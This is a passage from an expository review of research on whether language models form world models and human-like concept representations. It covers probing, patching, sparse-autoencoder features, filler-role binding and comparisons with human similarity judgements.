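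Jin and Rinard also report that the hidden states carry information about commands the model hasn't written yet. Two commands ahead, the strongest probe scored 77.3%, slightly more than the 75.6% from assuming nothing changes. One command ahead, the probe scored 79.2%, less than the 83.9% from the same assumption.

The Karel experiment is relevant to Bender and Koller's Java example, although the model they imagined saw no inputs or outputs. They accepted that a learner could get meaning from programs paired with tests if its developers had equipped it to interpret the tests. The Karel model wasn't equipped this way and still learned to write correct programs. Unlike the Othello studies, the experiment didn't involve editing the model's hidden states, so it is stronger evidence that those states represent meaning than that the model uses the representations.

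### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan, written as lists of directions such as "east" and "north". The models gave a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Their hidden states also seemed to contain the taxi's current location.

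The researchers then reconstructed the street map that each model's routes implied. The maps included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The models also did badly when the researchers forced them to take detours, whereas a driver who knew the streets could plan a new route from wherever the detour led.

Vafa and colleagues explain the mismatch with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random and keeps track of nothing makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. So although a model that was right about every next move in every possible sequence would have recovered the rules completely, a model can be right almost every time without recovering any of them.

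A better test checks more moves ahead. Suppose the board has six rows, and the first column contains two discs in one board position and three in another. Both positions allow three more discs in that column, but only the first allows a fourth, so the difference appears only when you look four moves ahead.

Vafa and colleagues proposed two measures. Sequence distinction checks whether a model allows different continuations after sequences that lead to different states. Sequence compression checks whether it allows the same continuations after sequences that lead to the same state, such as two routes to one street corner. By these measures, the taxi models were far from recovering the map, and models trained on Othello and logic puzzles also did worse than earlier tests had suggested.

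### Orbits without a law of gravity

Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the geometry of their orbits, and Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits would also learn the law that explains them. They trained one with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

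They tested it with what they call an inductive bias probe. They train the model a little further on a small new task and see how it generalises, rather than reading its hidden states as an ordinary probe does. A model that represents masses, distances and speeds should quickly learn anything that depends on them in a simple way.

One new task was to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which is

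F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. The model's forces were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores distance altogether. When a simple method received the true masses, positions and speeds, the same search found the right law every time.

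A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so the model hardly needed to represent mass in its original training. This explains at most part of the failure. In one test, the researchers rescaled the forces within each solar system, which removed the effect of mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again returned a wrong formula.

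A careful conclusion from the five formulas is that the model didn't have Newton's law in a form it could use for the new task. They don't show that it contained five laws, since a search of this kind always returns a formula, even if none fits well. Predictions can be excellent without Newton's law, as Kepler's were.

The researchers also gave the task to three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments, with the force given for 10 of them, and had to predict the force for the rest. Most results were poor, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. The test was small and the models are no longer current.

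For Othello, the new task was to learn a random label, 0 or 1, for each board. The researchers trained the model on 100 examples and checked whether it gave the same label to a board reached by different orders of moves. A transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and one starting from random weights scored 0.71. The model that had learned Othello was also worse at treating different boards differently, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. It was particularly likely to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves.

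This result is compatible with the experiments that edited the board, which tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board to choose legal moves. A model can do that without relying on the board when it learns something new. The trained model did have an advantage on tasks about real properties of the board. It learned to identify which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a model that started from random weights. What it had learned about the board therefore helped with more than predicting moves, even if it didn't shape how the model generalised arbitrary labels.

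### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Random test games may miss the positions where a model goes wrong. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) therefore uses opponents that search for them. It tests 24 transformers trained on chess games. Those trained on the most data made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The opponents played White and always moved legally. The strongest one chose the move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

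A model is sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. None of the 24 models was sound. One trained on 10 million random games eventually made an illegal move in 97% of games against the strongest opponent and in 67% of games against an opponent that moved at random. By comparison, a model that chose legal moves 99.75% of the time, with independent errors, would make at least one illegal move in only about 17% of games in which it moved 75 times.

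A model trained on 16 million human games failed much less often, in just under 40% of games against the strongest opponent, when the games began with openings from its training data. When they began with 60 random legal moves instead, it failed in 86%. Human players choose good moves, so their games cover only a small part of what is possible, and the model had learned the rules less well outside that part.

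The researchers also used a probe to read the board from the model's last layer. An opponent that tried to make this probe fail was often no better at provoking illegal moves than one that moved at random. In models with plenty of training data, most of the illegal moves it provoked were also illegal on the board the probe read, so the model had the information it needed to avoid them but didn't use it. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has little causal role in most of their models.

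That conclusion is less certain than the one about soundness. Unlike the Othello researchers, they didn't edit the model's representation of the board to see whether its moves changed, and they probed only the last layer. An earlier layer could use the board to choose a move, and the last layer might then represent the board and the move in separate directions.

### From games to language

The successes and failures partly reflect different standards. The Othello edits tested whether a particular state influences the next move, while the taxi and chess studies tested whether a model follows the rules throughout long and unusual sequences. A model fails the soundness standard if it makes even one illegal move. None of these studies gave the same tests to people, who can know the rules of chess and still make an illegal move, or know a city well and draw a distorted map of it. So an imperfect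 world model is not in itself evidence that a model differs from people.

The results also depend on what good prediction requires. In Othello, a model can't reliably tell whether a move is legal without tracking the colours of the discs, so training favours representing them. In the Connect-4 example, a model can ignore almost everything, and a model can predict orbits without representing the planets' masses. Models seem to learn as much about a world as their predictions require, which may be only a small part of it.

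Training data also matters. Othello-GPT's error rate was 5.17% when trained on expert games and 0.01% when trained on random ones. But there were only about 140,000 expert games, so the difference may come from the amount of data as much as its variety. In chess, more data made the models more robust, whatever kind of games they were trained on.

Othello-GPT refutes the general claim that predicting the next token can produce only surface statistics. Its training data never mentioned a board, yet the model developed an internal representation of one and used it. Yuan and Søgaard also present their results as a counterexample to the symbol grounding problem, which is harder to accept. As with swapping "north" and "south", someone could rotate the Othello board 180 degrees and rename every square to match, and exactly the same lists of moves would be legal. The lists therefore can't determine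 which corner of a real board "A1" names.

Language is also messier than a game. A list of Othello moves determines the position of every disc, but a story leaves most facts about its characters unstated. Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games with one fixed set of rules, whereas a large language model learns from texts about countless situations, some of them false or fictional. This variety may make the model much more likely to develop general representations, or much more likely to rely on local ones. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) notes that earlier studies of this kind mostly used small transformers trained from scratch. It tested large language models after further training on planning problems and found that they had only partly recovered the underlying world.

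## Changing representations inside large language models

The Othello researchers could edit a board because they knew which moves the edited board allowed. Ordinary text has no such rules, but for many short questions we know how the answer should change if one fact changes. If a model is about to name the capital of Texas, and a researcher replaces whatever stands for Texas in its hidden states with whatever stands for California, the model should answer "Sacramento". Such experiments test whether a large language model uses the information that a probe can find.

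### Patching, steering and sparse autoencoders

Patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) used texts such as "The linguist will see the student. The student will be seen by the", which a model should continue with "linguist". Zhang and McCoy ran the same text with "actor" in place of "linguist", replaced one hidden state with its counterpart from the first run, and measured how far the prediction moved from "actor" towards "linguist". The patch worked at the subject of the first sentence in early layers and at the last token in late layers. A successful patch shows that the copied state carries the difference between the two texts and that later layers use it, but it doesn't show how the state encodes that difference.

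Steering adds a multiple of a direction to a hidden state, as in the Othello edits. Researchers often get the direction by averaging hidden states from texts that share a property. If the output changes as expected, the direction can influence the model's behaviour. But the model may not rely on that direction in normal use, especially if the researchers had to add a large multiple of it.

A sparse autoencoder finds many candidate directions without anyone choosing the properties in advance. Researchers use it because a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model fits in more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. The autoencoder in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), *Scaling Monosemanticity*, approximates a hidden state x as a sum of feature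 directions dᵢ:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a fixed vector and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i. To get the strength, the autoencoder takes the dot product of x with a learned vector, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises active features, so most strengths end up at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

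The penalty makes the features depend on the size of the dictionary, which is the full set of directions. In the first section's example, "bank" had the hidden state (2.5, 1.5) after "river". A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) for water and (0, 1) for money reconstructs this state exactly, with strengths of 2.5 and 1.5, which total 4. A larger dictionary might have room for a "river bank" direction that points towards (2.5, 1.5). This reconstructs the state equally well with a single strength of √8.5, or about 2.9, so training favours it. The water feature would then be inactive for "river bank", even though the language model had not changed.

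### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from March 2024. The autoencoders learned dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the hidden states. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

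The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To check whether the bridge is present when the feature is active, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 examples that activated it. The examples that activated it strongly all fitted the label well. Other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions also activated it, but more weakly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post, objects that most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge, so a name based on its strongest examples is misleading. Both descriptions can be correct if weak activations are much more common than strong ones.

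There is less evidence about sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active whenever the bridge is present. Anthropic reports that it responds to discussions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to pictures of it, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. These examples show that the feature applies widely, but not how often it fails to activate when the bridge is mentioned. Average sensitivity tends to fall as dictionaries grow, as one would expect from the "river bank" example.

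When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude began mentioning the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. According to the critical post, the feature was set to ten times its normal maximum, a level that ordinary text would never produce. The experiment shows that the feature can make Claude talk about the bridge, but not that Claude uses it to understand sentences about the bridge. A feature that merely made the words "Golden Gate Bridge" more likely could have the same effect.

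The bridge is also an unusually clear case. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that just under half of the features seemed interpretable, and that Claude itself did the interpreting. It also notes that an interpretable feature is not necessarily a representation.

### Features shared across languages

A shared feature for "small" and the Chinese "小" would be evidence that a model represents more than the form of words, since the two share no letters. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to imitate part of the model's computation. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the features affected each other and the answer, then labelled the features and grouped similar ones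 by hand. Because the graph describes the imitation rather than Claude itself, they tested it by changing the same features in Claude.

Researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed independent of language, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified graphs.

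Next, the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. Claude then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the question used. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features produced the opposite of "hot" in the right language, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The model therefore represents the word, the operation and the language separately enough for researchers to change each one independently.

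The synonym features needed about four times their normal strength to change the answer, and the main experiment used six times, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how Claude normally answers such questions. Without changing any features, Lindsey and colleagues also measured how much the features active in a paragraph overlapped with those active in its translation, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

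These results fit Hinton's picture of words becoming features that interact. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that a model handles only strings, though Bender could reply that words and their translations occur in similar contexts. The features are abstracted from particular words, but this doesn't show that they are connected to actual small things. The abstraction is also incomplete, because English seems to be the default. The shared features for "large" often promote English words more directly than French or Chinese ones.

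### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by using a memorised link between the two cities, or by first working out that the state is Texas. The graph for this prompt contained a chain from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker and Claude named other state capitals. Claude gave answers that weren't capitals when they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer, since the prompt still contained "Dallas". The swapped features acted as a false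 belief about the state, and "Sacramento" would be the correct answer if that belief were true.

The graph contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well as the two-step one. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings about models' internal mechanisms increasingly undermine the view that the models merely imitate linguistic patterns. They also think that using several different mechanisms in parallel sets the models apart from people. The Dallas example supports their first point better than their second, because a person could also both remember the link between Dallas and Austin and be able to work it out.

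This example was also selected from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Swapping words the model hasn't said

A July 2026 paper from Anthropic tested two-step questions more systematically and without labels chosen by hand. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the directions that make a model more likely to say a particular token, now or later in the text. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in a hidden state h would change the final hidden states from that position onwards:

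J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Averaging over 1,000 prompts is meant to separate a general tendency to say a word from the word's role in one particular text. Multiplying J by the matrix that converts final hidden states into token scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary, labeled with that token. The method misses concepts that take more than one token to name.

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider, but the "spider" direction was strong in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the hidden states and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, a swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

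The "ant" direction might already have partly encoded "6", in which case the swap would have inserted the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the results. Swapping the unspoken concept took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model then computes the answer from the concept.

These directions make up a small part of the hidden states but have a large effect on the model's answers. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a representation of each unspoken concept by averaging hidden states from prompts that implied it. The word directions accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variation in these representations. Swapping only that part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, while swapping the much larger remainder did so 28% of the time. When the researchers also stopped the remainder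 from altering the word directions, the success rate of the second swap fell to 6%. We could therefore read a concept from the remainder very accurately with a probe and still learn little about how the model answers the question.

One representation can also serve several purposes. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when applied at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

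Whether a model uses a word direction also depends on the task. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one after a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" direction was present in both cases, so the information that kept the continuation in Spanish must have come from elsewhere in the hidden states. An intervention may therefore fail because it changed a copy of the information that the model doesn't use for that task.

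The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of how information becomes conscious in the brain. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), and their questions influenced the Anthropic paper while it was in progress. The swaps are evidence about how the model uses information whether or not that comparison is right.

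### Keeping track of who has what

To represent a sentence, a model must represent how the concepts in it are related, as well as the concepts themselves. "Ann has the pen and Bob has the cup" involves the same people and objects as "Ann has the cup and Bob has the pen". If a hidden state were the sum of one vector for each concept, the two sentences would have the same representation. Matching each object to its owner is an example of entity binding, part of what cognitive scientists call the binding problem.

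A model could have a separate feature for every combination, such as "Ann has the pen". But with 1,000 people and 1,000 objects, it would need a million features, and learning about Ann's pen would teach it nothing about Ann's cup. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described a more economical method, which represents a structure as a set of fillers, each bound to a role. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object. In general,

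h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b then convert the sum into a hidden state.

For the list Q M Z, suppose the fillers are single numbers, with Q = 1, M = 2 and Z = 3. Let the roles be first = (1, 1, 0), second = (1, −1, 0) and third = (0, 0, 1), and leave out W and b. The list becomes

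1(1, 1, 0) + 2(1, −1, 0) + 3(0, 0, 1) = (3, −1, 3)

The reverse order, Z M Q, gives (5, 1, 1), so the two lists have different vectors. Half the sum of the first two numbers gives the first letter. For Q M Z, this is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which stands for Q. To change that letter to U, which is 4, we subtract (1, 1, 0) and add (4, 4, 0). The result, (6, 2, 3), is the vector for U M Z.

### Testing for fillers and roles

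In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) used a method called DISCOVER to test whether trained networks represent information this way. In their simplest example, a network learns to reverse lists of letters. Its encoder turns Q M Z into a single vector, and its decoder turns that vector into Z M Q. The network isn't a transformer, and its design has no explicit fillers or roles.

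The researchers first propose a set of roles, such as each letter's position from the left, its position from the right, or both. DISCOVER then learns W, b, and vectors for the letters and roles so that the equation's output is as close as possible to the encoder's vector for each list. Finally, the researchers give the decoder the equation's vector for a new list instead of the encoder's. If the decoder still produces the reversed list, the equation has captured the information the decoder needs.

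This worked for at least 99.98% of lists in each of ten trained networks when positions were counted from both ends. Counting from the right worked almost as well, but counting from the left did poorly, which makes sense for a network that has to output the last letter first. Giving every letter the same role, which discards the order, also did poorly. The equation was also accurate for small transformers.

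McCoy and colleagues then applied DISCOVER to GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They replaced the hidden states for the varying parts of each problem, at every layer, with vectors from the equation. With the best set of roles, accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task. In this set, each hidden state encodes all the tokens so far, using task-specific roles such as "adjective describing the object".

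Replacement alone is not conclusive because the equation's vectors, which are built from the correct words and roles, may contain information that the model's own states have lost. This may have happened in another of the paper's experiments, in which a separate network reconstructed complex sentences from the hidden state at the final full stop. It got 71% exactly right using GPT-OSS's own middle-layer states and 96% using the equation's versions. McCoy and colleagues think the equation gives a cleaner version of a structure that the model only approximates.

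Editing the model's own states is a better test. The researchers gave GPT-OSS the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", then subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the one for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. The model then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved adjectives worked 98% of the time. In a coding task that required remembering which letters belonged to which list, edits that moved a letter from one list to another worked 95% of the time. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

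Editing the hidden states at a word's own position was usually enough to change that word. The researchers had to edit other positions too when changing a role, so information about structure seems to be more spread out.

The edits alone don't rule out a separate feature for every combination, such as "polite economists", so McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out of DISCOVER's training. If the model gave each combination an unrelated vector, DISCOVER could place the words in the missing combinations correctly only by chance. With three of them, it would be right one time in six. It did much better than chance on every task except arithmetic, which suggests that GPT-OSS builds the combinations from reusable parts.

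Zhang and McCoy used the same kind of equation to predict the effects of patching. Instead of copying a hidden state from the "linguist" text, they calculated the difference between "linguist" and "actor" as subjects and applied it. In three language models, the results had a correlation above 0.999 with those of ordinary patching. This high correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because separate features for "linguist as subject" and "actor as subject" would predict the same difference.

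Zhang and McCoy also used the equation to construct probes for a sentence's subject, verb and object. These probes were about as accurate as ordinary trained ones. Together, they can serve as a simple propositional probe, which reads out a statement such as "the actor will see the chef" instead of a single property.

People still had to choose the roles, and the texts were short and followed fixed patterns. The equation also doesn't explain how a transformer computes these vectors. The equation is relevant to the comparison with people because one long-standing theory holds that human thought combines symbols in structured ways. If that theory is right, the models share an important part of the organisation of human thought. But cognitive scientists dispute the theory, and McCoy and colleagues say that only studies of brain recordings could show whether the brain uses the same kind of structure.

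### New meanings that models encode but don't use

GPT-OSS had learned English grammar and Python in training, but *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether models could use meanings that existed only in the prompt. The researchers assigned ordinary, unrelated words to the squares of a grid, then gave a model the list of words visited on a long random walk between neighbouring squares. As the walk went on, the hidden states for words from nearby squares became more similar, so the arrangement of the states came to resemble the grid.

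The four models, versions of Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 with 4 to 27 billion weights, were good at continuing the walk. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply. Their hidden states matched the grid about equally well in both cases, so a failure to encode the grid can't explain the difference.

In another task, the models saw the walk and then examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it. On a grid of 16 words, they got about 40% right, barely better than guessing by elimination. The six examples and the question used 13 different words, so guessing one of the other three would be right a third of the time. When Lepori and colleagues included every word's coordinates in the prompt, some models got more than 75% right. These models could learn the rule but struggled to apply it to a grid they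 had to infer.

Neighbours on the grid may have similar hidden states partly because self-attention can produce similar hidden states for words that often occur together. This could happen even if no later part of the model uses this similarity to treat the words as places on a grid.

Reasoning models had some success but were still unreliable. People might also find it hard to infer a grid from a long list of words, so the failures don't by themselves show that models differ from us. But the failures do limit what the successful edits can show. A model trained on vast amounts of English and code has had many chances to learn to use subjects, objects and variables, but it has had no such practice with a grid that first appears in the prompt.

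## Comparisons with human judgements about words and concepts

Changing a hidden state can show that a model uses a concept, but not that the model groups it with the same concepts as people do. Two people can both use the word "whale" fluently even if one groups whales with sharks and the other with cows. Psychologists have mapped such groupings for more than fifty years, and researchers now give many of the same tasks to language models. The results are some of the most direct evidence on likeness, the claim that models and people organise meaning in the same way.

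### Three tasks and a way to compare the results

In a rating task, people place words on a scale. For example, they might rate from 0 to 5 how strongly they experience a rose by smelling it. Psychologists average many people's answers and publish the averages as norms, which can cover tens of thousands of words.

In an odd-one-out task, people see three items, such as a dog, a cat and a car, and pick the one least like the other two. They don't have to interpret a numerical rating scale, and the third item provides context. People group the dog with the cat when the third item is a car, but perhaps not when it is a wolf.

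An item's typicality is how good an example of its category it is. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, although they know that both are birds.

A person's answers and a model's hidden states have no units in common. Representational similarity analysis gets around this by comparing distances within each system. Suppose people and a model give these distances, where a larger number means less similar:

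| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 1 | 2 |
| Dog and car | 5 | 7 |
| Cat and car | 6 | 6 |

From nearest to furthest, the pairs rank 1, 2, 3 for people and 1, 3, 2 for the model. The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. Here it is 1 − 6(0 + 1 + 1)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. People and the model agree that the dog and the cat are closest, but disagree about which animal is further from the car. An ordinary correlation, which uses the distances themselves instead of their ranks, would be 0.93, so scores from different studies aren't always comparable.

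Rotating a model's vectors doesn't change the distances between them, so comparing distances doesn't require matching individual coordinates. But the comparison doesn't show why two concepts are close together. One system might put dogs near cats because both are pets, and another because both have fur.

The method also assumes that each pair has a single distance. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that people's similarity judgements violate this assumption because they depend on order and context. In his best-known example, people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) notes that distances can still predict human judgements very well if the weight of each dimension varies with context. A single table of distances is therefore a simplification for people as well as for models.

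### Feelings, senses and movements

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 English words on 18 scales. Seven scales measure qualities that are not directly about the body, such as pleasantness, excitement and concreteness. Six measure how strongly people experience what a word refers to through a particular sense, and five measure how strongly they experience it through actions of a body part, such as the mouth or the torso. The human ratings came from two published sets of norms, with 829 and 3,500 raters.

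GPT-4's ratings agreed very well with people's average ratings for pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.93), but less well for touch (0.76) and for actions of the hand and arm (0.66).

The researchers also compared individuals. For each scale, they measured how well pairs of people agreed with each other and how well each run of a model agreed with each person. The table counts the cases in which a model was not reliably further from a person than people are from each other:

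| Scales | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4 accounts for all six sensory and motor cases. The researchers also used representational similarity analysis to combine the scales of each kind. By this measure, OpenAI's two models resembled people only slightly less on the sensory scales than on the non-sensorimotor ones, but much less on the motor scales. Google's two models did much worse on both.

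The human benchmark uses 22,730 pairs of people for each non-sensorimotor scale, but only 105 for each sensory scale and 196 for each motor scale, because few raters had rated enough of the same words. These small samples leave the size of the gap uncertain, but they don't explain why the models failed more often on the sensory and motor scales, since small samples make a real difference harder to detect.

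It is also unclear whose experience the ratings describe. The models first replied that they had no body to experience things with, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience each thing. A person born without a sense of smell could also estimate how strongly other people experience a rose through smell. High agreement therefore shows that a model has information about human experience, but not that its own concept of a rose has the same structure as ours. Low agreement is more informative, because it means the model couldn't predict what people would say.

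GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, improved most over the two text-only models on scales related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement in OpenAI's models and 26% in Google's. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4, so images may not be the main reason for GPT-4's success. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

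### The odd one out among 1,854 objects

Rating scales cover only the properties that researchers choose. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) instead tried to infer from odd-one-out choices which properties matter. They collected 4.7 million choices each from GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, covering 1,854 everyday objects, and compared them with 4.7 million that people had made in an earlier study. People and Gemini saw photographs, while GPT-3.5 got the objects' names and definitions.

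A program then gave each object a list of numbers, none of them negative and most of them close to zero, and adjusted them to predict the choices. The probability that objects i and j stay together, leaving out k, is

exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

where x is an object's list of numbers. For example, suppose there are two dimensions, one for animals and one for vehicles, with dog = (2, 0), cat = (2, 0) and car = (0, 2). The dot product of "dog" and "cat" is 4 and the other two are 0, so the car is the odd one out with a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + 2), or about 96%.

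The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model, the number already found for people. Of GPT-3.5's dimensions, 31 correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. This is a fairly loose standard, since at a correlation of 0.4 one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. The models also had narrower ones, such as vegetables and headwear.

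People had separate dimensions for red, white and black, which neither model had. GPT-3.5 may have lacked them partly because it was not given the photographs, and a definition of an apple doesn't specify whether the apple in the picture was red or green. Gemini was given the photographs, so this can't explain why it lacked them too.

People also seem to use more dimensions when they judge objects. Predicting judgements almost as well as the full set of dimensions could took only 3 to 8 dimensions per object for GPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini, compared with 7 to 13 for people. The word "human-like" in the title is fair for the broad categories, but much less so for the details.

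### Concepts inferred from definitions

Single words are often ambiguous, which makes it hard to study concepts with them. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave a model definitions and had it supply the words. The prompt contained example definitions with the right words, followed by a new definition such as "Earth's natural satellite". Llama 3, a model with 70 billion parameters and no instruction training, gave the exact word about 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24.

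The model couldn't do this just by copying. When the prompt's only example paired the definition being tested with a nonsense label, the model repeated the label. As the researchers added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

The researchers then took the hidden state from which the model predicted each word and used these states to predict human judgements:

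| | FastText word vectors | Llama 3 hidden states | Ceiling from agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of word pairs (rank correlation) | 0.46 | 0.78 | |
| Odd-one-out choices | 43.5% | 52.4% | 67.7% |
| Category of an object | 77.9% | 90.6% | |

Guessing would get 33.3% of the odd-one-out choices right, so the hidden states' accuracy is a little over halfway between guessing and the ceiling. The researchers also predicted ratings of objects within a category, such as how fast different animals are. The correlation with human ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and property, with a median of 0.82.

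These results matter for Hinton's claim because they concern the model's hidden states rather than its answers, and because the model was trained only to predict text. They also show that processing the context adds a lot to what static word vectors contain.

Colour was again a weak point. The hidden states did worst at predicting the odd one out when people had relied on colour or texture. As in the comparison with GPT-3.5, only the people had seen pictures. But Xu, Peng and colleagues found weaknesses on sensory scales with words alone, so this difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

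If a model differs from people only in its concepts of colour or movement, the likeness is incomplete, but its other concepts may still be organised like ours. Xu, Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people blind from birth learned about colour mainly by inference and differed markedly from sighted people in what they knew about it. That difference is not a reason to conclude that blind people don't represent meaning the way people do.

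### Robins, penguins and compression

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) studied both category membership and typicality. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic 1970s experiments and obtained vectors for them from over 40 models. For each model, they grouped the items with k-means, a method that assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

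Adjusted mutual information measures how well such groups match the human categories, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.45 using their embeddings and about 0.55 using their best layers. One version of BERT, with only 340 million weights, reached 0.60. Word2Vec and GloVe did about as well as current models at their best, so recovering category boundaries is no evidence that transformers have a special grasp of meaning.

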